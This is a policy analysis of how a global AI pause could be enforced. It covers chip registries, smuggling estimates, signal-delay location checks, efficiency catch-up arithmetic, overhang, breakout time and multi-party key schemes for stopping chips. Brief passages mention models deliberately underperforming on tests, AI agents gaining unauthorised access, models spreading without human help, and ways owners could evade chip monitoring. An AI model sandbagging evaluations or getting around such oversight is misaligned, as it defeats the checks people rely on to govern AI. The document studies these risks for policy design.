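Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international AI agreements, and seven include a registry of chip locations. In the version they favour, inspectors track every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. By default, chips may not be transferred outside the monitored system, and a factory that inspectors can't track has to stop production. Owners declare their existing chips when the agreement begins.

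The registry would also have to track chips after installation, as owners move, sell and eventually scrap them. If owners could write off chips as broken without proving that they had been destroyed, false write-offs of 1% of the stock would remove about half a million H100-equivalents from the registry in a year.

Companies and governments already keep many of the necessary records, but for other purposes:

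| Stage | What a registry would need | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | An identity number for each working chip | Manufacturers' production records |
| Sale | The buyer and the chips' numbers | Invoices and company accounts |
| Export | The destination and final user | Customs declarations and export licences |
| Installation | The building and the operator | Equipment listed in tax accounts, electricity bills |
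| Use | The customer renting the chip | Cloud companies' billing data |
| Disposal | Proof of destruction | Owners' own accounts |

Nvidia and other vendors often deliver chips to companies that assemble servers and then sell the servers, so the vendors' sales records don't show where those chips end up. Tax accounts show what equipment cost, but they don't have to identify each chip.

Cloud billing data are more useful. Ansari rates them as ready to use now, because cloud companies already log the type of chip, the hours each customer uses and the network connections between machines. But a company that runs its own chips doesn't appear in these data, and a customer can avoid attention by splitting its work among several clouds. Under one proposal Ansari describes, each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and send a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. Providers would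 have to share their totals to catch a customer that used several clouds.

Electricity bills can be used to find large sites, but not to tell what the power is for. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, and so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 megawatts.

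### How many chips smugglers have moved

American export controls test how well these records work against people who want to evade them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch reached the figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100-equivalents) were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed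 had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither allegation had been proved in court, so Epoch discounted both. It then assumed that investigators detect roughly a quarter of all smuggling, a rate based partly on tax evasion, and arrived at about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method starts from China's black market, where journalists had counted dozens of vendors. Epoch assumed that 38 to 150 vendors operated in 2024 and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It multiplied these figures, made similar assumptions for 2025, allowed for buyers who don't go through vendors, and arrived at about 700,000 chips.

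The detection rate is close to a guess, and Epoch AI says the evidence is too weak to tell whether it is 10% or 80%. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is fairly close to Epoch's, but it builds on an earlier CNAS estimate whose method Epoch also borrowed, so the agreement adds little support. Trade data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

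A 3% leak would not by itself prevent a 90% cut. But 660,000 H100-equivalents have the computing power of about 75,000 Rubin GPUs, so a government that gathered them in one place would have a frontier cluster. The chips are probably scattered now, since one vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without smuggling them, and Epoch's figures exclude these rentals. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the US Commerce Department took a first step in November 2026 towards blocking Chinese companies' access to overseas clusters that could train advanced models.

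### Locating a chip by signal delay

A registry entry becomes wrong if the chip moves and no one updates it. Location checks would let a regulator test whether a chip is still where its owner says, without sending an inspector.

A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to go both ways. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

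300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The chip is therefore at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. It is probably much closer, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of such delay adds 150 kilometres to the limit.

If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not in mainland China, because a signal could not get there and back in that time. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could easily reply that fast. With several servers, a regulator can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. The prototypes that locate an H100 to within about 50 miles need much faster replies. A single server could establish that distance only if the round trip took no more than about half a millisecond.

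An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer. The check can therefore prove that a chip is in a permitted area, but not that it has left, since a slow reply might come from a smuggled chip or from one in the right building on a congested network. Regulators would repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

An owner who put an ordinary computer near the server would gain nothing, because that computer would have to forward each number to the real chip and wait for the signature. But an owner who extracted the chip's private key could answer from anywhere. An owner could also disconnect the chip, so regulators would need a rule for missed checks, such as an inspection after a certain number of them.

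### The Chip Security Act

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act, which targets chip smuggling. The bill's main requirement is that the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported or re-exported to a foreign country, or transferred within one (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

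The Commerce Department could choose facility inspections or company statements as the mechanism instead of a location check by signal delay, so the law might produce little more than paperwork.

By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with few changes, according to people who spoke to Eastland. The leaders had not yet released the defence bill, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

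John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, supports the bill and argues that it would protect American industry and limit adversaries' computing power. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell where it goes.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes his summary of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, so the only evidence is Foster's account.

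Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues by contrast that the bill is too weak. It allows "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips in or out, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. Rehman also considers a year far too long to wait. The first objection is more serious for a pause, because a government planning to evade it would know when to expect the inspectors.

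On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track where processors are, for audits by the US government. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but the requirement covers only one class of customer, and the announcement does not show how well the software would resist tampering by a chip's owner.

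Neither the bill nor Nvidia's rule would apply to chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. Both measures could help build a record of exported chips, but a registry for a global pause would also need to include those in the United States.

### Small and undeclared sites

Knowing who owns a chip is also easier than knowing which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner, but has identified the sites of only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

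Data centres become harder to recognise from the outside as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this single analysis.

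They also cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals them. Newer chips make such sites harder to rule out because more computing power fits under the same power limit. By NVIDIA's figures, a 10-megawatt site holds about 4,000 Rubin GPUs, with the 8-bit speed of about 35,000 H100s. Running for 150 days at 50% utilisation, they would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 45 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

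Production records can set an upper limit on the number of chips at such sites, even if nobody finds the sites, because the hidden chips can't outnumber those that were made but never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without an identified owner, leaving about a million untraced. That would still be enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 each.

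To find secret chip sites, inspectors would probably need help from people who work there. The US Senate has passed a bill, described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected from illegal chip exporters. Such rewards work best against operations with many employees, and a container with a hundred chips might need only a few people. If a government ran the secret site, it would not fine itself, so there would be no fine to fund a reward.

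## How much time a pause would buy

Some chips would escape any pause, and their owners would try to get more out of them. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If it grows fast enough, developers could make up for the missing chips before the pause ends.

### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose a pause divides a developer's compute by k, while better methods multiply its algorithmic efficiency by g every year. After t years, each remaining chip achieves as much as gᵗ chips did at the start. The developer is back where it began when gᵗ equals k, so the time in years is:

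t = ln k ÷ ln g

A 90% cut makes k equal to 10, and a 99% cut makes it 100. The growth rate g is much less certain. *The Closing Window* reports published estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is 2.7-fold a year, and the fast end of the study's 95% interval is about 6-fold.

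| Growth in efficiency per year | Source of the rate | Years to catch up after a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *The Closing Window*, low end | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, fast end | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | Illustration, between the other rates | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | *The Closing Window*, high end | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Developers' effective compute is their compute multiplied by the gains in efficiency. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a two-year pause that cuts compute by 99% would leave them with about one eleventh of the effective compute they had at the start. If efficiency grows 60-fold a year, they would be back to their starting level after 13 months and would end the pause with 36 times as much effective compute as they began with.

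Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI models become more compute-efficient, giving half the weight to one based on the falling compute needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions. The combined estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. At that rate, efficiency gains would make up for a 90% cut in compute in about two and a half years, though it could take anywhere from one year to five and a half.

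The formula gives only the time until developers return to their starting point. Without a pause they would have moved ahead, because the compute used for frontier training has been growing about 4.5-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model needs ten times today's effective compute and methods improve 3-fold a year. Without a pause, developers would reach that level in about 11 months. With a 90% cut in compute, they would need a hundredfold improvement from methods alone, which would take 4.2 years. If the cut lasted that long, it would delay the dangerous model by more than three years, rather than the 2.1 in the table.

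### Why the real delay could be longer or shorter

Researchers also need compute to test ideas for better methods. Tadepalli reports two conflicting results from Whitfill and Wu on how easily AI companies can replace compute with researchers. When they counted all research compute, companies could replace it fairly easily, but when they counted only experiments near the scale of frontier models, companies couldn't replace it at all. If the second result is right, a pause would also slow efficiency gains. If methods improved half as fast (1.7-fold a year instead of 3-fold), all the times in the table's first row would double.

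Many improvements also work best in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without individual innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of that gain depended on scale. The improvements that didn't depend on scale raised efficiency about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 9% a year. At that rate, greater efficiency would take about 26 years to make up for a 90% cut.

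That figure is far too optimistic for a large developer. After a 99% cut, the 150-day run on 100,000 Rubin GPUs in the earlier example would still use 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer would presumably keep much of the benefit of scale. The result matters more for hidden laboratories with a few dozen chips, which might progress much more slowly than the headline rates suggest. They could still contribute, though, since many past improvements came from small experiments.

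AI systems could shorten the delay by doing some of the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of that work it does per unit of compute both grow fast enough. Both did in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as the probability of such an acceleration. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because each doubling of accumulated research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 needed for progress to keep accelerating.

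These conditions do not depend on the number of chips, so in the model, a permanent 99% cut in chips would delay runaway progress but could not prevent it if the conditions held. However, the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which many pauses would restrict most.

Buterin's soft pause would probably buy more time than a pause on training alone, because AI systems that do AI research run on inference compute. The soft pause would switch off most of these systems, along with everyone else's AI services, while a pause on training alone would leave them all working on better methods. The soft pause would also be far more disruptive.

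### How many frontier runs would be left

The world will have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, according to the projection in the section on finding chips. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, but he didn't specify the type of chip. If they were Blackwell Ultra GPUs, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the cluster would equal about 250,000 H100s. The table assumes a cluster of that size and a five-month run.

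| | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Compute left in the world (H100-equivalents) | 5.3 million | 530,000 |
| Astra-sized clusters it could form if pooled | About 21 | About 2 |
| Time for one Astra-sized run on a tenth or a hundredth of the original cluster | About 4 years | About 42 years |

After a 99% cut, the remaining compute could therefore produce two models like Astra in five months or none for decades, depending on whether somebody can bring it together. (The last row leaves out better methods, which would shorten both times.)

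Slowing every chip to 1% of its speed would spread the remaining compute so thinly that a developer would need 10 million throttled chips to match a cluster of 100,000 normal ones. Gaps in coverage are more dangerous, because the uncovered chips would still run at full speed and might all belong to one government. A pause that left 1% of the world's compute in laptops would be much safer than one that left 1% in a military data centre, although both would cut compute by 99%.

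### Training across distant sites

Having their chips scattered would delay developers less if they could train a model without bringing the chips together. By April 2026, when Ansari reviewed the research, startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

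The arithmetic suggests that the connections are not much of an obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes. A site that sent a full copy every 38 minutes would need:

20 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 2,280 seconds ≈ 9 megabytes a second

Many home broadband connections can do this. The largest open models have about a terabyte of weights, which would need 50 times as much capacity, but those connections could handle that with the hundredfold compression researchers already use.

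These models are still tiny by frontier standards. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 18,000 times less than the Rubin run. Ansari cites Kryś and colleagues, who found it unclear whether these methods could keep up with the frontier. Research has continued since, and *The Closing Window* lists several papers from 2026, including one by Charles and colleagues, who claim in their title that a method called DiLoCo "scales reliably and robustly".

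Splitting up a run could also hide it from cloud companies. In an example from RAND, a developer hides the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. The Rubin run would need more than a million such jobs, which would be far harder to hide.

Each site in a scheme like INTELLECT-1 needs enough memory for its own copy of the model. *The Closing Window* therefore suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that failed, they could extend monitoring to smaller clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. All of these measures would make a pause more intrusive, and a capable adversary might disguise the traffic. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs.

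### What happens when the pause ends

Chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. People who work on AI call this overhang. *Pause For Thought*, an essay about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, explains the worry that developers can find and fix problems as models improve gradually, but might be unprepared for a model far more powerful than any before it.

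Imagine that governments stop frontier training for two years while factories keep making chips. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be 6.25 times as large at the end. If methods improve 3-fold a year, they will be nine times as efficient. Together that gives:

6.25 × 9 ≈ 56 times the effective compute

A developer that had kept its share of the world's chips could now train a model that used to take 150 days in under three. Without the pause, it would have reached the same point, but would have built and tested a series of intermediate models along the way.

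The example exaggerates the problem for a soft pause. Companies would have little money or reason to buy chips they couldn't switch on, unless they expected the pause to end soon. Under a pause on training alone, they would keep buying GPUs to serve customers, so a large overhang would be much more likely.

One remedy is to stop making the chips, which would reduce the jump in the example from 56-fold to ninefold. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* calls this simple because there are so few suppliers. It adds that factories could keep making phone chips while inspectors checked that they made no AI chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the op-ed on the hardwired pause, proposes also phasing out existing training chips. This addresses overhang most fully but makes the pause harder to reverse.

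Regulators could instead raise the speed limit in steps. If chips had been slowed to 1% of normal speed and regulators doubled the limit every three months, the chips would take about 20 months to return to full speed. Developers would have time to test each generation of models before training a much larger one. But the chips would need several speed settings, and companies would press regulators to skip steps while expensive hardware was partly idle.

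In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan suggests using the extra chips a company gains during a pause for safety research. In Gan's model, an AI company normally uses half its compute for research that makes models more capable, and its total compute doubles every six months. If it postpones that research for a year, its compute quadruples in the meantime. It can then do the same research at the same pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest to make models safer.

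In Gan's main scenario, the company first spends all its compute on safety, then resumes development and gives safety whatever compute it can spare. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep both danger and delay within the scenario's limits. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. A regulator would also have to stop the company from spending its extra compute on faster development. Buterin's version of a pause could not work this way, because safety researchers would lose their compute too.

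### How much warning a violation would give

Any pause on training has to allow some models and forbid others. Allowing everything just short of the dangerous level would leave very little time to react if somebody broke the rules.

In nuclear negotiations, a country's breakout time is how long it would need to build a bomb after breaking an agreement. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more. Negotiators could set the limit in an AI pause the same way, by working backwards from how long other governments would need to notice a violation and stop it.

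Suppose a pause limits models to a hundredth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. A government that secretly increased its effective compute tenfold a year would need two years to close the gap. If the limit were a tenth of the dangerous level, it would need one year. The stronger models permitted under that limit might also help with its research, and if they doubled the speed of progress, it would need only six months. Other governments that took nine months to respond would be in time under the lower limit, but too late if the gap closed in six months.

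This feedback makes AI harder to control than uranium, because a stock of enriched uranium does not help a country enrich more. Forecasts of AI progress are so uncertain that governments might have to aim for a breakout time of two or three years to be reasonably confident of getting one year. They could lengthen the breakout time by forbidding more models or allowing each developer fewer chips.

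Supporters of what *Pause For Thought* calls a "surgical pause" would do nearly the opposite. They want to stop just before AI becomes dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models, and a country with a two-year lead can stop for almost two years without its rivals overtaking it. Stopping that late would leave the shortest breakout time. It would also depend on knowing how close the danger was and how far behind the rivals were, and *Pause For Thought* concedes that people might know neither.

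Governments would also struggle to lower the limit later. If somebody leaked a better method, it could bring permitted models closer to the dangerous level, but people may already have copied those models. A terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers save many copies during training. According to *The Closing Window*, nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone.

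### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote *The Closing Window* in August 2026. The paper lists 15 developments that could make a future pause impossible and examines whether governments could undo each one.

Barnett considers four of them reversible: technical subversion of chip monitoring, the political influence of AI companies, countries refusing inspections, and a lack of credible punishment for violations. He considers six difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips, new factories outside the monitored supply chain, and a society that has come to depend on AI. He rates the remaining five as almost impossible to undo: better algorithms, new kinds of AI that need much less compute, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release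 of a model that can survive and spread without human help.

Many of these problems would make others worse. For example, better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, so each untracked chip matters more. Governments that expect a pause might also add to these problems by stockpiling chips before it starts.

Barnett can't say when it would be too late, so he recommends acting early. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for the cheap measures he proposes, such as tracking chips, improving monitoring and keeping the supply chain concentrated. It is a weaker argument for expensive restrictions, since it could justify imposing them at almost any time.

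*Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, at which training runs become too small for anyone to enforce the rules. The catch-up formula roughly estimates when that might happen. A site just small enough to escape reliable satellite detection holds about 4,000 Rubin GPUs. A run that needs 100,000 of them today would fit on 4,000 once methods became 25 times as efficient. That would take 2.9 years if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, and less than 10 months if it grew 60-fold a year.

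If algorithms became 3 times as efficient every year, they would be about 59,000 times as efficient after ten years, and two chips could then do work that took 100,000 at the start. A ten-year pause like the hardwired one therefore can't rely on chips alone unless progress in algorithms slows enormously. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research in any pause longer than a few months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limits on dangerous research as well as on the size of training runs.

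Inspectors could interview researchers regularly about their work. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. Interviews would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Countries that stay outside

A pause could also help whoever refuses to join it. President Trump made this objection in September 2026, writing that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). *Pause For Thought* argues that a badly enforced pause would likewise mainly hold back the companies that care most about safety, because they are the most likely to obey.

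Fithian expects that China would find it hard to cheat on a pause it had joined, because it has less AI hardware than OpenAI. By Epoch AI's figures, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the rest of the world had about 18 million. If China stayed out of the pause and everyone else cut their compute by 99%, the rest of the world would have about 180,000 left, and China would have about 11 times as much.

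Those 2 million would make about eight Astra-sized clusters, though they are split among many companies and some are used to serve customers. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A pause without China might therefore delay the most advanced AI by about a year, after which Chinese developers would determine how fast it advances.

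A slowdown would use up the lead more gradually. If American companies developed AI at half speed while a rival six months behind continued at full speed, the rival would catch up in a year. Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports Amodei's argument that slowing down somewhat "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", but he was discussing a speed limit that the United States and its adversaries would accept together. NPR reports that Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until they can ensure that AI stays under human control.

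Other countries could slow China without its agreement by withholding chips and the machines that make them. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign parts. He thinks supply controls could slow a determined superpower a great deal, though imposing a pause on it would be much harder than getting it to agree to one.

*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that governments will probably never establish an effective global pause, and that one would do more harm than good. The main danger it describes is that institutions powerful enough to enforce a pause everywhere could lead to a permanent global tyranny. On that view, including China would make the pause both more effective and more dangerous.

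## Who could order a pause and who could end it

The danger of a pause depends on who can start it, who can prolong it, and whether the same few people can do both. Buterin would leave the decision to three international bodies, any one of which could stop the world's industrial AI chips by not signing. He doesn't name the bodies or say how they should decide.

### One key, three keys or seven

If one government held the only key, it could order a pause within hours, but every other country would depend on its honesty, computer security and the outcome of its elections.

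A larger group could instead decide by majority, using a threshold signature. For example, seven bodies could each hold a share of one private key, with at least five needed to produce a valid signature. They never have to assemble the whole key in one place. The chip checks the signature against a single public key, so the group can replace a member by issuing new shares without changing any chips, as long as the members destroy the old shares.

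If chips need signatures from k of n bodies to run, n − k + 1 refusals will stop them, so a five-of-seven rule lets any three bodies impose a pause. The number of signatures needed to run the chips and the number of refusals needed to stop them always add up to n + 1. For a given n, requiring more refusals to start a pause therefore means that someone could break it by stealing or coercing fewer signatures.

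| Arrangement | One holder refuses to sign | One holder is silent | Somebody forces one holder to sign during a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | All chips stop | All chips stop | The pause ends |
| All of three | All chips stop | All chips stop | The pause holds if another holder still refuses |
| Five of seven | Chips keep running | Chips keep running | The pause holds if three others still refuse |

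Somebody could also force a holder to refuse. That would stop every chip under the first two arrangements and achieve nothing under the third.

A rough calculation shows how the arrangements compare when the holders have to judge a danger for themselves. Suppose each holder has a 50% chance of recognising a real emergency and refusing to sign, and a 5% chance of refusing in a false alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three of seven recognise the emergency is:

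1 − (1 + 7 + 21) ÷ 2⁷ ≈ 77%

| Signatures needed to run | Chance of a pause in a real emergency | Chance of a pause in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 50% | 5% |
| Three of three | 88% | 14% |
| Two of three | 50% | 0.7% |
| Five of seven | 77% | 0.4% |
| Four of seven | 50% | 0.02% |

Requiring five of seven key holders to agree looks like a good compromise, and much better than leaving the decision to one government. But it depends heavily on the holders being independent. Seven bodies that all relied on American intelligence, or on Chinese funding, would tend to make the same mistakes and act more like a single holder. Choosing holders with different interests probably matters more than choosing many holders.

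### What silence should mean

In Buterin's scheme, chips stop unless they keep receiving approval, so that a pause also reaches disconnected chips. But an institution can fail to send approval because its board is deadlocked or its director is in hospital, and the chips would then stop without any evidence that AI has become dangerous.

A chip could still stop without a signature, but each body's computers would sign automatically every week unless its board voted to withhold the signature. A deadlocked board would then leave the chips running, while a wrecked computer would still count as a missing signature. However, signing automatically would require each body to keep its share of the key on a working machine, where it is easier to steal than in a vault.

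A rule that requires every signature also invites extortion. Any of the three bodies, or a government that controlled one, could demand concessions in return for signing, and it would have 52 opportunities a year. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can similarly block resolutions, but their vetoes leave things as they are, while a missing signature would halt most of the world's AI.

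### Incidents, capabilities and votes

Something would have to prompt the holders to refuse, most obviously an incident. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to tell each other about serious ones. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo proposes notification when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face in July would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The threshold for stopping the world's AI chips would presumably have to be higher than either.

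An incident is good evidence, but it comes late, and companies may not report it. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents.

A capability threshold could trigger a pause earlier. The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow frontier AI aggressively once it reaches about the level of an "Automated Coder", at which companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI. The group's members give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for reaching this level. They warn against waiting for it, because the government might change its mind, or developers might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that this one had been reached. Companies could deliberately make their models perform badly in tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further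 on the tested tasks.

The group's preferred trigger, if governments have time to prepare it, is a risk estimate. Independent assessors inside each company would judge the chance that its work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit such as 1% a month. That isn't a cautious limit. With three companies at 1% a month each, the total risk after 17 months would be:

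1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%

The group thinks the United States might achieve this level while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. It concedes that companies would pressure the assessors and a hostile government could use the assessments against a company it disliked, because nobody can prove that a judgement was biased.

Voters can order a pause without a measurement and can respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but they have their own interests and may take too long. One solution is to combine a vote with an automatic trigger. A confirmed incident or a failed test would start a pause of perhaps 30 days, and the key-holders would have to vote to extend it. A false alarm would still interrupt AI services for a month, so the automatic trigger would need a high threshold.

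### How a pause would end

Unless the designers set a separate rule for ending a pause, the rule for starting one also determines how hard it is to end. If chips need signatures from all three bodies to keep running, any one body can start a pause by withholding its signature and continue it indefinitely. If chips need five of seven signatures, any three bodies acting together can do the same.

Automatic expiry would prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, uses it for emergencies. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits on AI immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the member governments in charge approved it.

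A pause is awkward to end automatically when chips need permission to run, because somebody still has to give the permission. At the start of a pause, the key-holders could sign a message that becomes valid on day 90 and leave it sealed with trustees in several countries. Or a chip could restart by itself once its protected clock has counted two years without a signature. That would guard against the collapse of the key-holding institutions, but a smuggler would only have to store chips for two years to use them.

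The rules could also make later extensions harder to approve than the first. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60%. A pause with similar rules would be easy to begin but hard to prolong. The risk is that a government wanting its chips back could wait for the deadline and vote against an extension, even if the dangerous model was still stored on a disk.

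Release conditions would give the voters criteria for deciding whether to end a pause. The MIRI researchers suggest requiring a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. These conditions suit the halt they want, which could last decades. A pause of one or two years would need much narrower conditions, for example that investigators have found the cause of an incident and outsiders have tested the remedy. When OpenAI paused its own training in September 2026, it left itself to judge when the new safeguards were good enough.

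### Power over other people's computers

A hospital in Brazil could lose its AI software because a committee in Geneva failed to agree. Brazil's government might have no vote on the committee and no way to restart chips the hospital had paid for. This is the basic sovereignty objection, and threshold signatures don't resolve it for countries that hold no key.

The MIRI researchers accept that governments could misuse centralised data centres, monitored training runs and lists of AI researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence built by a private company. They would reduce the danger of abuse by sharing control among countries, defining the powers narrowly and making their use transparent. These safeguards are sensible, but the comparison with a privately controlled superintelligence will persuade only people who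 already believe that superintelligence may come soon.

A pause could also entrench the companies that are ahead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies in one country set the limits for everyone, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times. A soft pause would favour those companies less than a pause on training would, because they could not sell access to their existing models. They would still be more likely than small competitors to have the cash to survive a year without revenue.

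Buterin answers fears of abuse with an all-or-nothing switch. Nobody could use it to punish one country or spare one army, and any government that stopped the world's chips would stop its own. That would strongly deter a government that relies on AI as much as others do.

The switch protects countries well against selective punishment but badly against sabotage, partly because governments don't all rely on AI computing equally. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, so it would lose far more in a complete stop. A country that was losing the AI race, or planning a war it could fight without AI, might think a complete stop worth its own losses. The deterrent is also weak if the government that stops the chips has a secret stock of older ones without locks. It doesn't prevent extortion, because whoever makes the threat loses nothing as long as the victims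 give in. It also has no effect on anyone who wants AI to stop permanently.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft treaty gives most of the power to two governments. Any country could join, but the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which sets policy. The council could act only if all its members agreed, and each council member could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty. The council is kept small so that it can change the rules quickly.

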